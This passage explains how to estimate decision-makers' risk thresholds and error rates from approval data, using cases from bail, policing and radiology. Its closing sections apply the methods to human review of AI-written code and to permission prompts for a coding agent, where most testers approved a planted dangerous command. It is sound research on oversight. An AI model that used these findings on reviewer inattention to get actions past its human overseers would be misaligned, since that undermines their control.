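| Accepted | 800 | 850 | +50 |
| Accepted and bad | 80 | 92 | +12 |
| Accepted and good | 720 | 758 | +38 |
| Rejected and bad | Unknown | Unknown | −12 |
| Rejected and good | Unknown | Unknown | −38 |

The court accepts 50 more defendants and has 12 more failures, so the net failure rate of the added acceptances is 12/50, or 24%. The failure rate among all accepted defendants rises only from 10.0% to 10.8%. In general, if A is the share of cases that the reviewer accepts and B is the share that she accepts and that turn out bad, then

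net failure rate = (B₁ − B₀) / (A₁ − A₀)

where 1 stands for the cases with the recommendation and 0 for the others.

The same numbers can be used to judge whether the change was worthwhile. The total loss from errors changes by 12 × L_A − 38 × L_R, which is an increase if a bad acceptance is more than 3.2 times as harmful as a bad rejection. If L_A is 9 and L_R is 1, the recommendation adds 70 to the total loss. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate the change directly by giving each accepted bad case a score of 1, each accepted good case a score of −L_R/L_A, and each rejected case a score of 0. The difference between the two groups' average scores is the change in loss per case, in units of L_A. Repeating the calculation for many values of L_R/L_A shows where the estimated loss is lower with the recommendation.

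The analyst needs a further assumption to bound the threshold itself. Suppose the judge learns nothing new about risk from the recommendation and ranks defendants correctly by risk both with and without it. The 50 extra defendants are then the ones whose risk lies between her old and new thresholds. Their average risk is 24%, so the old threshold was at most 24% and the new one is at least 24%.

This estimate needs a lot of data because it divides one small difference by another. With 1,000 cases in each group, the standard error of the 24% is about 25 percentage points. Reducing it to 5 points would take about 25,500 cases in each group.

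### When decisions change in both directions

The net failure rate describes a real group only if the recommendation changes decisions in one direction. Suppose the recommendation leads the judge to release 100 people she would have jailed, 15 of whom fail, and to jail 50 people she would have released, 3 of whom would have failed. Acceptances again rise by 50 and failures by 12, so the net failure rate is 24%, although the failure rate is 15% among the newly released and would have been 6% among the newly jailed.

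This happened in the randomised Dane County trial of a pretrial risk tool, described earlier. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial's first year. The judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a signed promise to return. The tool, the Public Safety Assessment, scored the risks of a missed court date, a new crime and a new violent crime, and a fixed formula turned the scores into a recommendation.

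The judge gave signature bonds to 705 of 943 defendants without the tool and to 705 of 948 with it. Imai and colleagues concluded that the tool had little overall effect on the judge's decisions, but a breakdown by Ben-Michael and colleagues suggests that two opposite changes cancelled each other out.

| What the tool recommended | Signature bonds when the judge did not see it | Signature bonds when the judge saw it |
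|---|---|---|
| Signature bond | 510 of 599 (85%) | 543 of 613 (89%) |
| Cash bail | 195 of 344 (57%) | 162 of 335 (48%) |

The judge agreed with the tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its advice and in about 76% after seeing it. The increase in the first row could be due to chance, but the drop in the second row is statistically significant.

The ratio formula gives an impossible net failure rate of 271% on the counts that Imai and colleagues published. In those counts, 211 defendants without the tool and 202 with it received a signature bond and then committed a new crime. As a share of all cases, acceptances fell by 0.4 percentage points with the tool, while failures fell by 1.1.

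The changes in the two errors are still meaningful. Per 1,000 cases, the judge released about 11 fewer people who committed a new crime and demanded bail from about 7 fewer people who would not have committed one. But the standard errors are 19 and 23, so we cannot conclude from the trial that either error changed. Ben-Michael and colleagues used updated outcomes for the same cases and also found no significant change in either error. They treat the result as an illustration of their method because the trial's full data were not yet ready.

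An analyst can reduce the problem by calculating the net failure rate separately for each recommendation. The tool produces advice for every case, even when the judge does not see it, so the comparison within each row of the table is still randomized. A judge who sees advice to release has little reason to become stricter with that defendant, but may respond differently to different defendants. Among women, the share with signature bonds rose from 79% without the tool to 84% with it, while among men it fell from 74% to 72%. Imai and colleagues call their evidence on this point suggestive because the sample included only 400 women.

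Imai and colleagues sort defendants by how they would behave after each decision. Safe defendants would commit no crime either way, preventable ones would commit one only if released, and risky ones would commit one regardless. The researchers can learn the direction of the tool's effect on each group from the trial, but to estimate its size, they assume that the recorded facts include everything the judge used that also predicts misconduct. They doubt this assumption because lawyers sometimes told the judge about a defendant's job or family, so they also calculate how the results would change if it were wrong.

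### When the recommendation affects outcomes directly

The argument about equal base rates assumes that the recommendation affects outcomes only through the decision to accept or reject. Ben-Michael and colleagues note that this assumption fails if the judge tells a defendant about the recommendation and the defendant behaves differently as a result. Imai and colleagues add that the tool may affect the conditions of release, such as monitoring.

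Even a small direct effect can distort the estimate. Suppose that in the example with 850 acceptances, the recommendation also prompts the court to send reminders, which prevent one failure in ten. The court then sees 83 failures instead of 92, and the added acceptances appear to have a failure rate of about 6% instead of 24%. An analyst would conclude that the court had found 50 very low-risk defendants to release, when the reminders had reduced failures among all released defendants.

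To avoid this, the court can keep reminders and supervision the same in both groups. If that is impossible, it can randomise reminders and supervision separately and estimate their effect.

### Comparing strict and lenient reviewers

Many courts cannot randomise a recommendation but already assign cases to judges more or less by chance, so an analyst can use differences between judges to estimate the risk of marginal cases. Suppose a strict judge accepts 70% of defendants, of whom 8% fail, and a lenient judge accepts 80%, of whom 10% fail. For every 100 defendants, the lenient judge accepts 10 more people and has 2.4 more failures (8.0 compared with 5.6), so the marginal defendants have a risk of 24%.

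This calculation relies on monotonicity, the assumption that the lenient judge would accept everyone the strict judge accepts. If both judges also estimate risk correctly, the strict judge's threshold is at most 24% and the lenient judge's is at least 24%.

Monotonicity fails if the judges differ in skill. Suppose the strict judge would have had 7.0 failures if she had accepted 80% of defendants. Then 1.4 of the 2.4 extra failures come from the lenient judge's higher acceptance rate, and 1.0 come from his poorer judgement. The true risk of the next 10 defendants the strict judge would accept is 14%, but assuming monotonicity gives an estimate of 24%. The study of radiologists described earlier found such differences in skill, so researchers need to justify the monotonicity assumption in each new setting.

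### Extrapolating to full acceptance

With enough judges, the analyst can try to estimate the base rate as well. A judge who accepted everyone would have a failure rate equal to the base rate, so the analyst plots each judge's failure rate against the share of defendants accepted and extends the fitted line to 100% acceptance. In the example, the failure rate rises by 2 percentage points for every 10 points of acceptance, which gives a base rate of 14%.

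The line also implies a marginal risk, the risk of the next defendant released, at each level of acceptance. If the failure rate is 0.2 × A − 0.06, failures as a share of all cases are A × (0.2 × A − 0.06). The marginal risk is the slope of that curve, 0.4 × A − 0.06. It is 22% for the strict judge, 26% for the lenient one and 34% for the last person a court could release. If the judges are equally skilled and estimate risk correctly, their thresholds are 22% and 26%.

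With a base rate, the analyst can calculate hit and false-alarm rates and apply signal detection theory. At a base rate of 14%, the strict judge's criterion is 0.21 and the lenient judge's is 0.58. If everyone beyond the lenient judge's limit instead had a risk of 24%, the base rate would be 12.8% and the criteria would be 0.24 and 0.63. The extrapolation barely changes the estimated gap between the judges, which is 0.37 in the first case and 0.39 in the second.

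A different assumption gives a much higher base rate from the same data. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2025) shows that the formula that produced the marginal risk of 24% can also give the base rate. This requires that, among cases with the same recorded facts, the effect of a change of reviewer on the chance of acceptance is unrelated to the case's true risk. A threshold makes this unlikely, because switching from a strict judge to a lenient one affects only defendants whose risk lies between the two thresholds. Chen, Li and Mao describe the conditions for an exact answer as overly strong.

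To study the effect of a recommendation, the analyst can plot failures against acceptances separately for cases with and without it. On the line above, failures should rise from 80 to about 94 per 1,000 cases when a court goes from accepting 80% of defendants to 85%. If they do, the judges have moved along the same curve, as they would if their thresholds had risen. If failures stay at 80, the whole curve has dropped, which suggests that the judges have better information or that safer defendants are arriving. Randomly assigning cases to each condition would rule out safer defendants as the explanation.

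### Judging overrides at the same acceptance rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, use the same kind of extrapolation to find out whether judges improve on an algorithm when they override it. They studied 37,855 cases and 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between 2016 and 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 12% of the cases where it recommended release and 54% of those where it recommended detention.

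A judge may override the algorithm because she has a different threshold or because she ranks defendants differently. To separate these reasons, Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, the researchers estimate what the failure rate would have been if the court had released the 80% with the lowest scores. A judge who follows the algorithm's ranking but uses a different threshold will have the same failure rate as the algorithm, so any difference comes from the ranking.

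Some defendants with low scores were in jail, so their outcomes are missing. Angelova and colleagues take everyone below a given score, plot the judges' failure rates in that group against their release rates, and extend the line to full release. They repeat this for many cut-off scores. The extrapolation is usually short, because many judges release nearly everyone with a low score. The method also doesn't assume monotonicity, which in this setting would require all judges to be equally good at predicting misconduct.

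An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by making their overrides at random. At the same release rates, the judges' failure rates were on average 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's.

The results depend on the assumption that judges are trying to prevent the misconduct that the researchers measured. A judge who cares mainly about violent crime may appear unskilled at preventing missed court dates when she is pursuing a different goal. Angelova and colleagues found similar results with narrower definitions of misconduct, including one limited to violent crime. Local law also requires judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, which makes the assumption safer here than in sentencing.

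This method compares judges and the algorithm without estimating anyone's threshold. All the judges in the study saw the algorithm's recommendations, so the data cannot show how they would have decided without them. Release rates dropped by nearly 14 percentage points at the score where the recommendation changed from release to detention, but that drop alone is not enough to determine how much risk the judges would accept.

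### Fitting the threshold and the spread of risk together

Simoiu and colleagues estimate thresholds more directly with their threshold test. They assume that each driver has some probability p of carrying contraband, that the officer knows p, and that he searches whenever p is above his threshold. They also assume that p follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with one parameter for the average and another for the spread. They then estimate the distribution and threshold that best reproduce both the share of drivers searched and the share of searches that find contraband.

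For bail, the inequality changes direction because the judge accepts defendants whose risk is below her threshold. The failure rate is the average risk of the defendants she accepts. The test then has to reproduce both that rate and the share accepted.

Two observed rates cannot determine three unknowns. Simoiu and colleagues give an example in which officers search 71% of red drivers and find contraband on 39% of those searched, and search 64% of blue drivers and find it on 44% of those searched. These figures fit thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 35% for blue drivers, which would mean officers treat red drivers more harshly. They fit equally well if the threshold for blue drivers is instead 25% and officers can more easily tell guilty blue drivers from innocent ones.

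The test therefore adds assumptions that apply across many police departments. The average risk of a group in a department depends on one number for the group and one for the department, and the spread of risk is modeled the same way. The threshold can differ for every combination of group and department. With two groups, there are two more unknowns than observed rates, however many departments there are, so assumptions about how thresholds vary across departments have to supply the missing information. With three groups, four departments are enough for the number of observed rates to match the number of unknowns.

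Simoiu and colleagues applied the test to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest police departments in North Carolina. They report that infra-marginality makes simple comparisons of success rates misleading in practice.

### A faster version

The beta distribution makes the test slow. Pierson, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *Fast Threshold Tests for Detecting Discrimination*, replace it with a distribution built from two bell curves of equal width, one for people carrying contraband and one for everyone else. This is the model from signal detection theory, with base rate π, sensitivity d' and criterion c, so that

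share accepted = (1 − π) × Φ(c + d'/2) + π × Φ(c − d'/2)

failure rate = π × Φ(c − d'/2) / share accepted

The same conversion as before gives the risk threshold, whose log-odds equal d' × c plus the log-odds of π. Pierson and colleagues require equal widths because otherwise stronger evidence would not always mean higher risk, and a cut-off on the evidence would no longer match a cut-off on risk.

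Pierson and colleagues tested the method on 2.7 million pedestrian stops in New York and cut the computing time from hours to minutes. The speed matters because a careful analyst will refit the model under many assumptions. They ran it nearly 100 times in less than a day, which would otherwise have taken about two months.

### Adapting the test to automation

The two-curve version shows what an analyst would have to assume about a recommendation. In the randomised court, judges accept 800 defendants with 80 failures when they don't see the advice, and 850 with 92 failures when they do. Every row of this table reproduces those four numbers exactly.

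| Assumed base rate | Sensitivity (d') without and with | Rise in criterion (c) | Threshold without | Threshold with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 0.48, 0.36 | 0.24 | 16% | 16% |
| 14.8% | 0.91, 0.91 | 0.21 | 22% | 26% |
| 16% | 1.07, 1.11 | 0.21 | 25% | 30% |
| 20% | 1.53, 1.72 | 0.25 | 35% | 48% |

If the analyst assumes that the recommendation did not change the judges' sensitivity, only the second row is possible, and the threshold rose from 22% to 26%. But a slight change in sensitivity changes the estimate a lot. The threshold did not move if the judges became worse at telling defendants apart (first row), and it rose by 13 percentage points if they became better at it (last row). The criterion rises by a similar amount in all four rows, so the analyst can report that rise with more confidence than the rise in the threshold.

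Data from several courts can replace the assumption of unchanged sensitivity. For court j, with M equal to 1 when judges see the recommendation, the model would be

log-odds of the base rate = u_j + M × d_u

sensitivity = v_j + M × d_v

log-odds of the threshold = w_j + M × d_w

The three changes are different explanations for a new acceptance rate. d_u measures a change in the overall risk of arriving defendants, d_v a change in the judges' information or attention, and d_w a change in their threshold. Each court supplies four observed rates and adds three unknowns, while the three changes are the same in every court, so three courts are enough in principle to estimate all the unknowns. If the courts randomise the recommendation, d_u is zero by design and two courts are enough.

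In practice the analyst needs more courts than that, and their rates have to differ, because three courts with identical rates would provide no more information than one. Assuming that the recommendation has the same effect in every court is also a strong assumption, since judges in a court with many dangerous defendants may respond to it differently from judges elsewhere. With enough courts, the analyst can let the threshold changes vary around an average, as in the hierarchical models for risk scores.

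The test still relies on the original's other assumptions, that judges in the same court share a threshold, apply it without error and estimate risk correctly. If a recommendation lowered the judges' estimates of risk, the fitted threshold would rise, as would the crossing point on a risk score, even if they still refused everyone whose risk they believed was above 20%.

An analyst can check the fitted model by simulating decisions from it and comparing them with data not used to fit it, such as the failure rate at each risk score. The analyst can also hide the outcomes in a dataset where all of them are known, such as a test with planted cases, and see whether the model recovers the right threshold.

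### Bounds on the missing outcomes

If none of these assumptions seems safe, the analyst can calculate the range of answers consistent with the known outcomes. Suppose a court accepts 80% of defendants and 10% of those fail, which is 8% of all defendants. The base rate of failure is then between 8%, if none of the rejected defendants would have failed, and 28%, if all of them would have. The hit rate could therefore be from 0 to 71%, and the false-alarm rate from 0 to 22%.

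In Dane County, the same reasoning gives a range from 28% to 47% for the share of defendants who would commit a new crime if the judge gave everyone a signature bond. The lower limit is the share who committed one under the judge's actual decisions. This limit relies on Imai and colleagues' assumption that cash bail never causes a crime, which could be wrong if raising the money strains a defendant's finances.

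Such ranges are often too wide to answer the question. When Angelova and colleagues assumed first that all the jailed defendants would have behaved well, and then that none would have, the share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anything from 0 to 98%.

Random assignment narrows the range of possible base rates because every group must have the same one. If the recommendation leads the court to accept 85% of defendants, with failures equal to 9.2% of all cases, those cases alone give a range of 9.2% to 24.2%. This range lies inside the one from the cases without the recommendation, so it applies to both groups. Very lenient judges narrow the range most. For example, a judge who accepts 95% of defendants, of whom 13% fail, would narrow it to 12.4% to 17.4%. The calculation does not require judges to be equally skilled or to rank defendants in the same order. If the ranges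 from two judges do not overlap, the analyst should suspect that they heard different kinds of cases.

Another way to narrow the range is to assume a limit on how much rejected cases can differ from accepted ones. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, describe a 2025 framework by Ashesh Rambachan and co-authors that bounds an algorithm's performance under various such restrictions. According to Chen, Li and Mao, an earlier paper by the same group uses the assignment of cases to different reviewers to bound how well risk scores predict.

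For example, suppose the analyst assumes that rejected defendants are at least as risky as accepted ones but no more than three times as risky. If 10% of accepted defendants fail, the rejected defendants' risk is between 10% and 30%, and the base rate is between 10% and 14%. If the judge estimates risk correctly and applies one threshold, that threshold must lie between the average risk of the people she accepts and that of the people she rejects, so it is between 10% and 30%. The analyst should report how the answer changes if the limit is two or five instead of three.

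The strictest restriction is that rejected cases would have failed exactly as often as accepted cases with the same recorded facts. Liu and colleagues show that this gives a single answer instead of a range. But it means that nothing the judge noticed beyond the recorded facts helped her predict risk. That may be reasonable for a bank whose software approves loans from a fixed list of facts, but it is a poor assumption for a judge who has read the police report.

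Liu and colleagues study whether one algorithm could be more accurate and fairer than another, but one of their rules also applies to measuring changes in a reviewer's threshold. The analyst must use the same possible values for the missing outcomes on both sides of a comparison. In the randomised court, the number of good defendants rejected per 1,000 could be anywhere from 38 to 188 without the recommendation and from 0 to 150 with it. Because the two groups share a base rate, the recommendation reduces this number by exactly 38, whatever that rate is. Subtracting one range from the other ignores the shared base rate and gives anything from a fall of 188 to a rise of 112. In a simple before-and-after comparison, where the base rate may have changed, the true effect could be anything from a fall of 200 to a rise of 150.

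## Estimating threshold changes when no outcomes are known

When nobody learns how any of the cases turned out, the analyst has only a list of approvals and refusals. This often happens when programmers approve or block an AI agent's commands. A risk score for each case can stand in for the missing outcomes.

### What an approval rate leaves open

A reviewer's rejection rate combines the bad cases she catches with the good ones she refuses by mistake. If π is the base rate, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

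rejection rate = π × H + (1 − π) × F

Walter and Irwig (1988) point out in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that one reviewer supplies only one independent frequency for estimating three unknowns, which are prevalence, the false positive rate and the false negative rate. Many combinations of case mix and threshold can therefore produce the same rejection rate.

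Software companies now face this problem on a large scale. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer asked them in June 2025 to double their output with AI. The company measured output by counting merged pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before adding them to the product. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The paper describes the share that was merged as "essentially flat", though a footnote shows that it fell from 91% to 85%.

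The table shows the risk thresholds that would produce each merge rate if reviewers had a d' of 1.5.

| Share of proposed changes that are bad | Threshold if 91% are merged | Threshold if 85% are merged |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 9% |
| 10% | 30% | 20% |
| 20% | 59% | 44% |

If 10% of the changes were bad throughout, the lower merge rate means that reviewers became stricter. But if the share of bad changes rose from 10% to 20%, reviewers became more lenient even though they refused more changes, because their threshold rose from 30% to 44%. Even if the merge rate had stayed at exactly 91%, reviewers could have become more lenient, because with the same rise in bad changes their threshold would have gone from 30% to 59%.

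The group of reviewers behind the merge rate also changed. The number of pull requests more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. At least one person reviewed 68% of pull requests, down from 89%, and an automated reviewer checked 84%, up from about 19%. Human reviews with a written comment fell from about 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. For these reasons, He and colleagues say the merge rate is weak evidence of quality.

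They look instead at what happened after merging. Pull requests that reversed earlier work did not become a larger share of the total, and authors were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. This is some evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but reversals reveal only the faults that somebody noticed in accepted changes. Not all the evidence suggested careless reading. AI-written changes drew about 9% more comments from people and took about 20% longer from first review to merge than other changes of similar size by the same author in the same month.

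Changes in the number of reviews and comments can also reflect case mix. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied public code from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. Weighting the data by contributor removed the gap. Comments per thousand lines of code also fell, which the paper treats as a hint of reduced attention. But that rate would also fall if reviewers left the same number of comments on longer changes, and at He and colleagues' company the median change grew from 35 to 61 lines.

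### What a randomised recommendation reveals

Randomising the recommendation solves the case-mix problem even when nobody knows any outcomes. Suppose a company puts a green "looks safe" banner on a random half of an agent's proposed actions, and a reviewer approves 90% of the actions without the banner and 94% of those with it. Apart from chance variation, the banner caused the increase.

In this case the analyst can also infer the direction of the threshold shift. The banner adds no information about any particular action, so if the reviewer still reads the actions as carefully and does not conclude that the agent is safer in general, her threshold must have risen. The size of the shift remains unknown. With a d' of 1.5, the threshold rose from 5% to 7% if 2% of the actions are bad, and from 27% to 39% if 10% are.

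A real recommendation depends on the case, so the overall change in approvals no longer shows which way the threshold moved. In McLaughlin and Spiess's two-number example, rejections fell from 90% to 70% although the threshold stayed fixed. The analyst should therefore calculate the change separately for each kind of advice, as in the Dane County trial. If the reviewer approves more of the actions that the tool flags, learning from the tool can't fully explain the increase, and either her threshold or her attention has changed.

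Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured a shift of this kind in a task with no agreed right answers. Online workers labelled the themes in 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York, some with suggested labels from a language model and others alone. Five people read each excerpt in each condition. Workers often adopted the suggestions, which significantly changed the distribution of labels. Those who saw suggestions felt more confident but were no faster. Because several labels were plausible for many excerpts, the experiment can't establish whether the suggestions' influence was good.

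### Estimating errors from repeated reviews

If several people review the same cases independently, we can estimate each person's error rates from their pattern of agreement, even without knowing the right answers. Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Statisticians call the model they used a latent-class model because the class of each case, good or bad, is hidden.

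The model assumes that once we know whether a case is bad, one reviewer's decision tells us nothing more about another's. The chance that three reviewers all reject a case is then

π × H₁ × H₂ × H₃ + (1 − π) × F₁ × F₂ × F₃

If the third reviewer accepts, (1 − H₃) and (1 − F₃) replace H₃ and F₃. Three reviewers can produce eight patterns of decisions, and because the patterns' shares add up to 100%, only seven of the frequencies are independent. The analyst can use these to solve for the seven unknowns, which are one base rate, three hit rates and three false-alarm rates. Two reviewers give only three independent frequencies, too few to solve for the five unknowns.

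Walter and Irwig give an example in which three radiologists read chest X-rays of 1,692 men who worked in asbestos mines and mills, looking for thickening of the lining of the lungs. All three found it in 34 men, and none did in 1,513. In 59 men, only the second reader found it.

The usual fitting method, the EM algorithm, starts from a guess about each man, such as the majority opinion. The analyst uses the guess to calculate each reader's hit rate and false-alarm rate, then uses those rates to calculate each man's probability of disease, given who flagged him. The new probabilities give better estimates of the rates, and the analyst repeats the two steps until the estimates barely change. At the final estimates, a man whom only the second reader flagged has about a 6% chance of disease, compared with 27% for a man whom only the first reader flagged. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical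 Ratings* describes an R package, rater, that fits the model, and the documentation of Stan, a programming language for statistics, gives the formula in a form users can code directly.

Walter and Irwig estimate that 5.4% of the men had the condition. The first two rows below follow from their estimates, and the rest come from the formulas used when the right answers are known.

| | Reader 1 | Reader 2 | Reader 3 |
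|---|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 76.5% | 64.4% | 74.9% |
| False-alarm rate | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.0% |
| Sensitivity (d') | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| Criterion (c) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| Implied risk threshold | 38% | 22% | 41% |

Walter and Irwig suggest that the second reader was either less accurate or used a different diagnostic strategy. Lower accuracy is more likely given the calculation, which puts the three criteria close together. But each criterion has a standard error of about 0.2, so a moderate difference could have gone undetected. The estimates are much less precise than they would be if the right answers were known. The first reader's hit rate has a standard error of 11 percentage points, which would have been about 4 if the researchers had known which 91 or so men had the disease.

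Two reviewers are enough to estimate error rates if both judge cases from two groups with different base rates. In *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, Hui and Walter (1980) assume that each reviewer has the same error rates in both groups. This leaves six unknowns (two base rates and four error rates) and six independent frequencies from which to estimate them. They applied the method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, given to 555 people in a school district and 1,322 at a sanatorium. The tests missed an estimated 3.4% and 3.1% of infections. In another study, of patients with confirmed tuberculosis, the same tests missed 3.0% and 3.3%.

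The method assumes that hit and false-alarm rates are the same in each group, which is more plausible for skin tests than for people. A skin test counts as positive when the swelling passes a fixed size, whatever the patient's background. But a reviewer with a fixed risk threshold should ask for less evidence in a group where bad cases are common, so both rates should differ between the groups. The assumption then contradicts the behaviour the analyst wants to study. It is safer if the reviewer can't tell which group a case comes from.

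The estimated base rates can also be wrong when the estimated error rates are close to the true ones. *Online Performance Estimation with Unlabeled Data* (2024) applied Hui and Walter's method to computer classifiers, with the right answers available to check the estimates. For one classifier, the estimated false-alarm rate was 10.1% and the true one 13.2%, and the estimated and true miss rates were almost identical. But the estimated base rates were 82% in the first group and 3.5% in the second, when the true ones were 64% and 12%. Using those estimates to convert a criterion into a risk threshold would make the odds at the threshold 2.6 times too high in the first group and 3.8 times too low in the second.

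Both methods have a mirror-image solution in which the labels for good and bad cases are swapped and every reviewer is usually wrong. The analyst has to rule it out by assuming that reviewers reject bad cases more often than good ones.

### How a shared recommendation breaks the model

Latent-class models require reviewers to make mistakes independently, but a shared recommendation leads them to make the same mistakes. Suppose three reviewers each copy a tool's advice on 60% of cases, chosen independently for each reviewer, and reject a random 10% of the rest. The tool advises rejecting 20% of cases. Each reviewer then rejects 64% of those cases and 4% of the others.

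An analyst who fits a latent-class model to the reviewers' decisions will estimate a base rate of 20%, a hit rate of 64% and a false-alarm rate of 4%, which gives a d' of 2.1. But the latent class that explains the reviewers' agreement is the tool's advice, not whether the case is bad. If the tool flags 70% of bad cases and 10% of good ones, the true base rate is 17%, and each reviewer has a hit rate of 46%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a d' of only 1.2. The analyst would get the same estimates if the tool gave its advice at random and the reviewers had no sensitivity at all.

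Adding reviewers would not expose the error. Four reviewers give 15 independent frequencies and nine unknowns, and Walter and Irwig note that the surplus allows a test of whether the model fits. Here the model would pass this test with any number of reviewers, because their decisions are independent once the tool's advice is fixed.

Reviewers can share errors even without a tool, since people with similar training tend to misjudge the same cases. Walter and Irwig explain that the model then overestimates these reviewers' accuracy and may underestimate that of a colleague whose errors are independent. They acknowledge that this may be why the first and third radiologists appeared more accurate than the second.

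Statisticians have tried to model the overlap. For language models that grade other systems' answers, Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, add a term for each pair of judges that measures how often the two vote the same way beyond what the right answer explains. In one of their examples, with three judges, the ordinary model gives the wrong answer a probability close to 1 even though it has each judge's error rates right. Their method outperformed the standard ones on three real datasets. But the analyst still has to choose a form for the overlap, and the decisions may not show which form is correct. *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2016) cites work by Albert and Dodd in which models with different kinds of overlap fitted the data equally well but gave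 different error rates.

A more reliable approach is to change the design so that three reviewers judge each case without the tool and a fourth judges it with the tool's advice. The fourth reviewer's error rates are then measured mainly against judgments that the advice has not influenced. Rotating people through the four roles would give an aided and an unaided criterion for each person. If the tool tends to make the same mistakes as unaided people, the aided reviewer's errors will still overlap with theirs to some extent.

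Measuring agreement between reviewers cannot replace this analysis. Reviewers who see the same recommendation agree more often, whether or not it is right. Walter and Irwig point out that kappa, the usual measure of agreement, falls when bad cases become rarer, even if the error rates stay the same.

### Planted cases and expert re-review

One way to avoid much of this is to plant both good and bad cases with known answers among the ordinary ones, then apply the formulas for known answers to the planted cases.

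Reviewers may notice that some cases are planted. If a reviewer catches half of ordinary bad cases, but recognises three in ten of the planted ones as tests and flags all of those, her measured hit rate is 65%. The error is worse if the recommendation makes planted cases easier to recognise, for example because the tool has no history on file for them. The inflated hit rate will then look like an effect of the recommendation.

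Planted cases may also be unusually easy. If a reviewer refuses 3% of good cases, and her d' is 2.5 for blatant dangers but 1.2 for ordinary ones, she will catch 73% of the blatant dangers and 25% of the ordinary ones. Schroeder and colleagues mixed check questions into their labelling task, and workers failed 11.6% of them, with no significant difference between those who saw suggestions and those who did not. But the researchers had chosen questions on which nearly everyone agreed, so the result suggests that workers understood the basics but is much weaker evidence that they read the harder excerpts carefully.

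The other approach is to have experts re-examine a random sample of real cases, including some that the reviewer approved. Suppose a reviewer has approved 9,700 of an agent's actions and refused 300. Experts check all 300 refusals and a random 500 of the approvals, and they find 60 bad actions among the refusals and 5 among the approvals. Scaling those 5 up to all 9,700 approvals gives about 97 bad approvals. The reviewer caught 60 of about 157 bad actions, a hit rate of 38%, and refused 240 of about 9,843 good ones, a false-alarm rate of 2.4%. With a base rate of 1.6%, her d' is 1.7 and her risk threshold is about 10%.

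Most of the uncertainty comes from the five missed cases. A 95% interval for that count gives a hit rate between 21% and 66% and a threshold between about 6% and 13%. Extra expert time should therefore go to the approvals.

The experts' mistakes can distort these estimates, and so can letting them see the recommendation. When Schroeder and colleagues graded language models against labels that people had made with the models' suggestions, the models' scores rose significantly. Even careful experts may define harm differently from the reviewer. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) describes this kind of gap between the labels researchers have and the outcomes decision-makers care about.

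### Permission prompts for a coding agent

A recent experiment with planted cases involves programmers who supervise an AI agent. The agent, Claude Code, is made by the AI company Anthropic and can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that an automated check called auto mode would replace most of these prompts by default on several plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) presents the company's evidence for that decision, so Anthropic was justifying its own product.

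In ordinary use, people approve 97% of the prompts. We can't tell from this rate alone whether they read them, because if one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. Anthropic takes the rate as a sign that many people click without reading, which may be right. It adds that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes. This shows that users do refuse things, but they may reject a plan they don't want even if it isn't dangerous.

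In the experiment, an outside firm recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, which gives the missing hit rate. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The fall in the hit rate from 17% to 5% could mean that testers became worse at recognising danger or that they needed more evidence before refusing. The false-alarm rate would distinguish the two, but Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands. Ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts, and nearly all of those refusals are false alarms if dangerous commands are rare. If the testers' false-alarm rate was 3% early in a session, the three explanations in the table fit the later hit rate equally well.

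| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Sensitivity (d') | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| Later, if testers recognise danger less well | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| Later, if testers need more evidence to refuse | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| Later, if testers read only 29% of prompts and approve the rest | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

In the third row, the odds of danger at which testers refuse have nearly doubled, so their risk threshold has risen. In the second row, the same conversion gives a lower threshold than before, but sensitivity is so low that the figure is almost meaningless. In the fourth row, testers' attention has lapsed, but they would judge a prompt exactly as before if they read it.

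The 3% false-alarm rate is a weak assumption because it comes from other people doing their own work. The testers' initial d' would be 1.37 if their early false-alarm rate was 1%, and 0.33 if it was 10%. The size of the change depends less on this assumption. The z-score of the hit rate fell by 0.69, so either the criterion rose by 0.69 with d' constant, or d' fell by 0.69 with the false-alarm rate constant, whatever that rate was.

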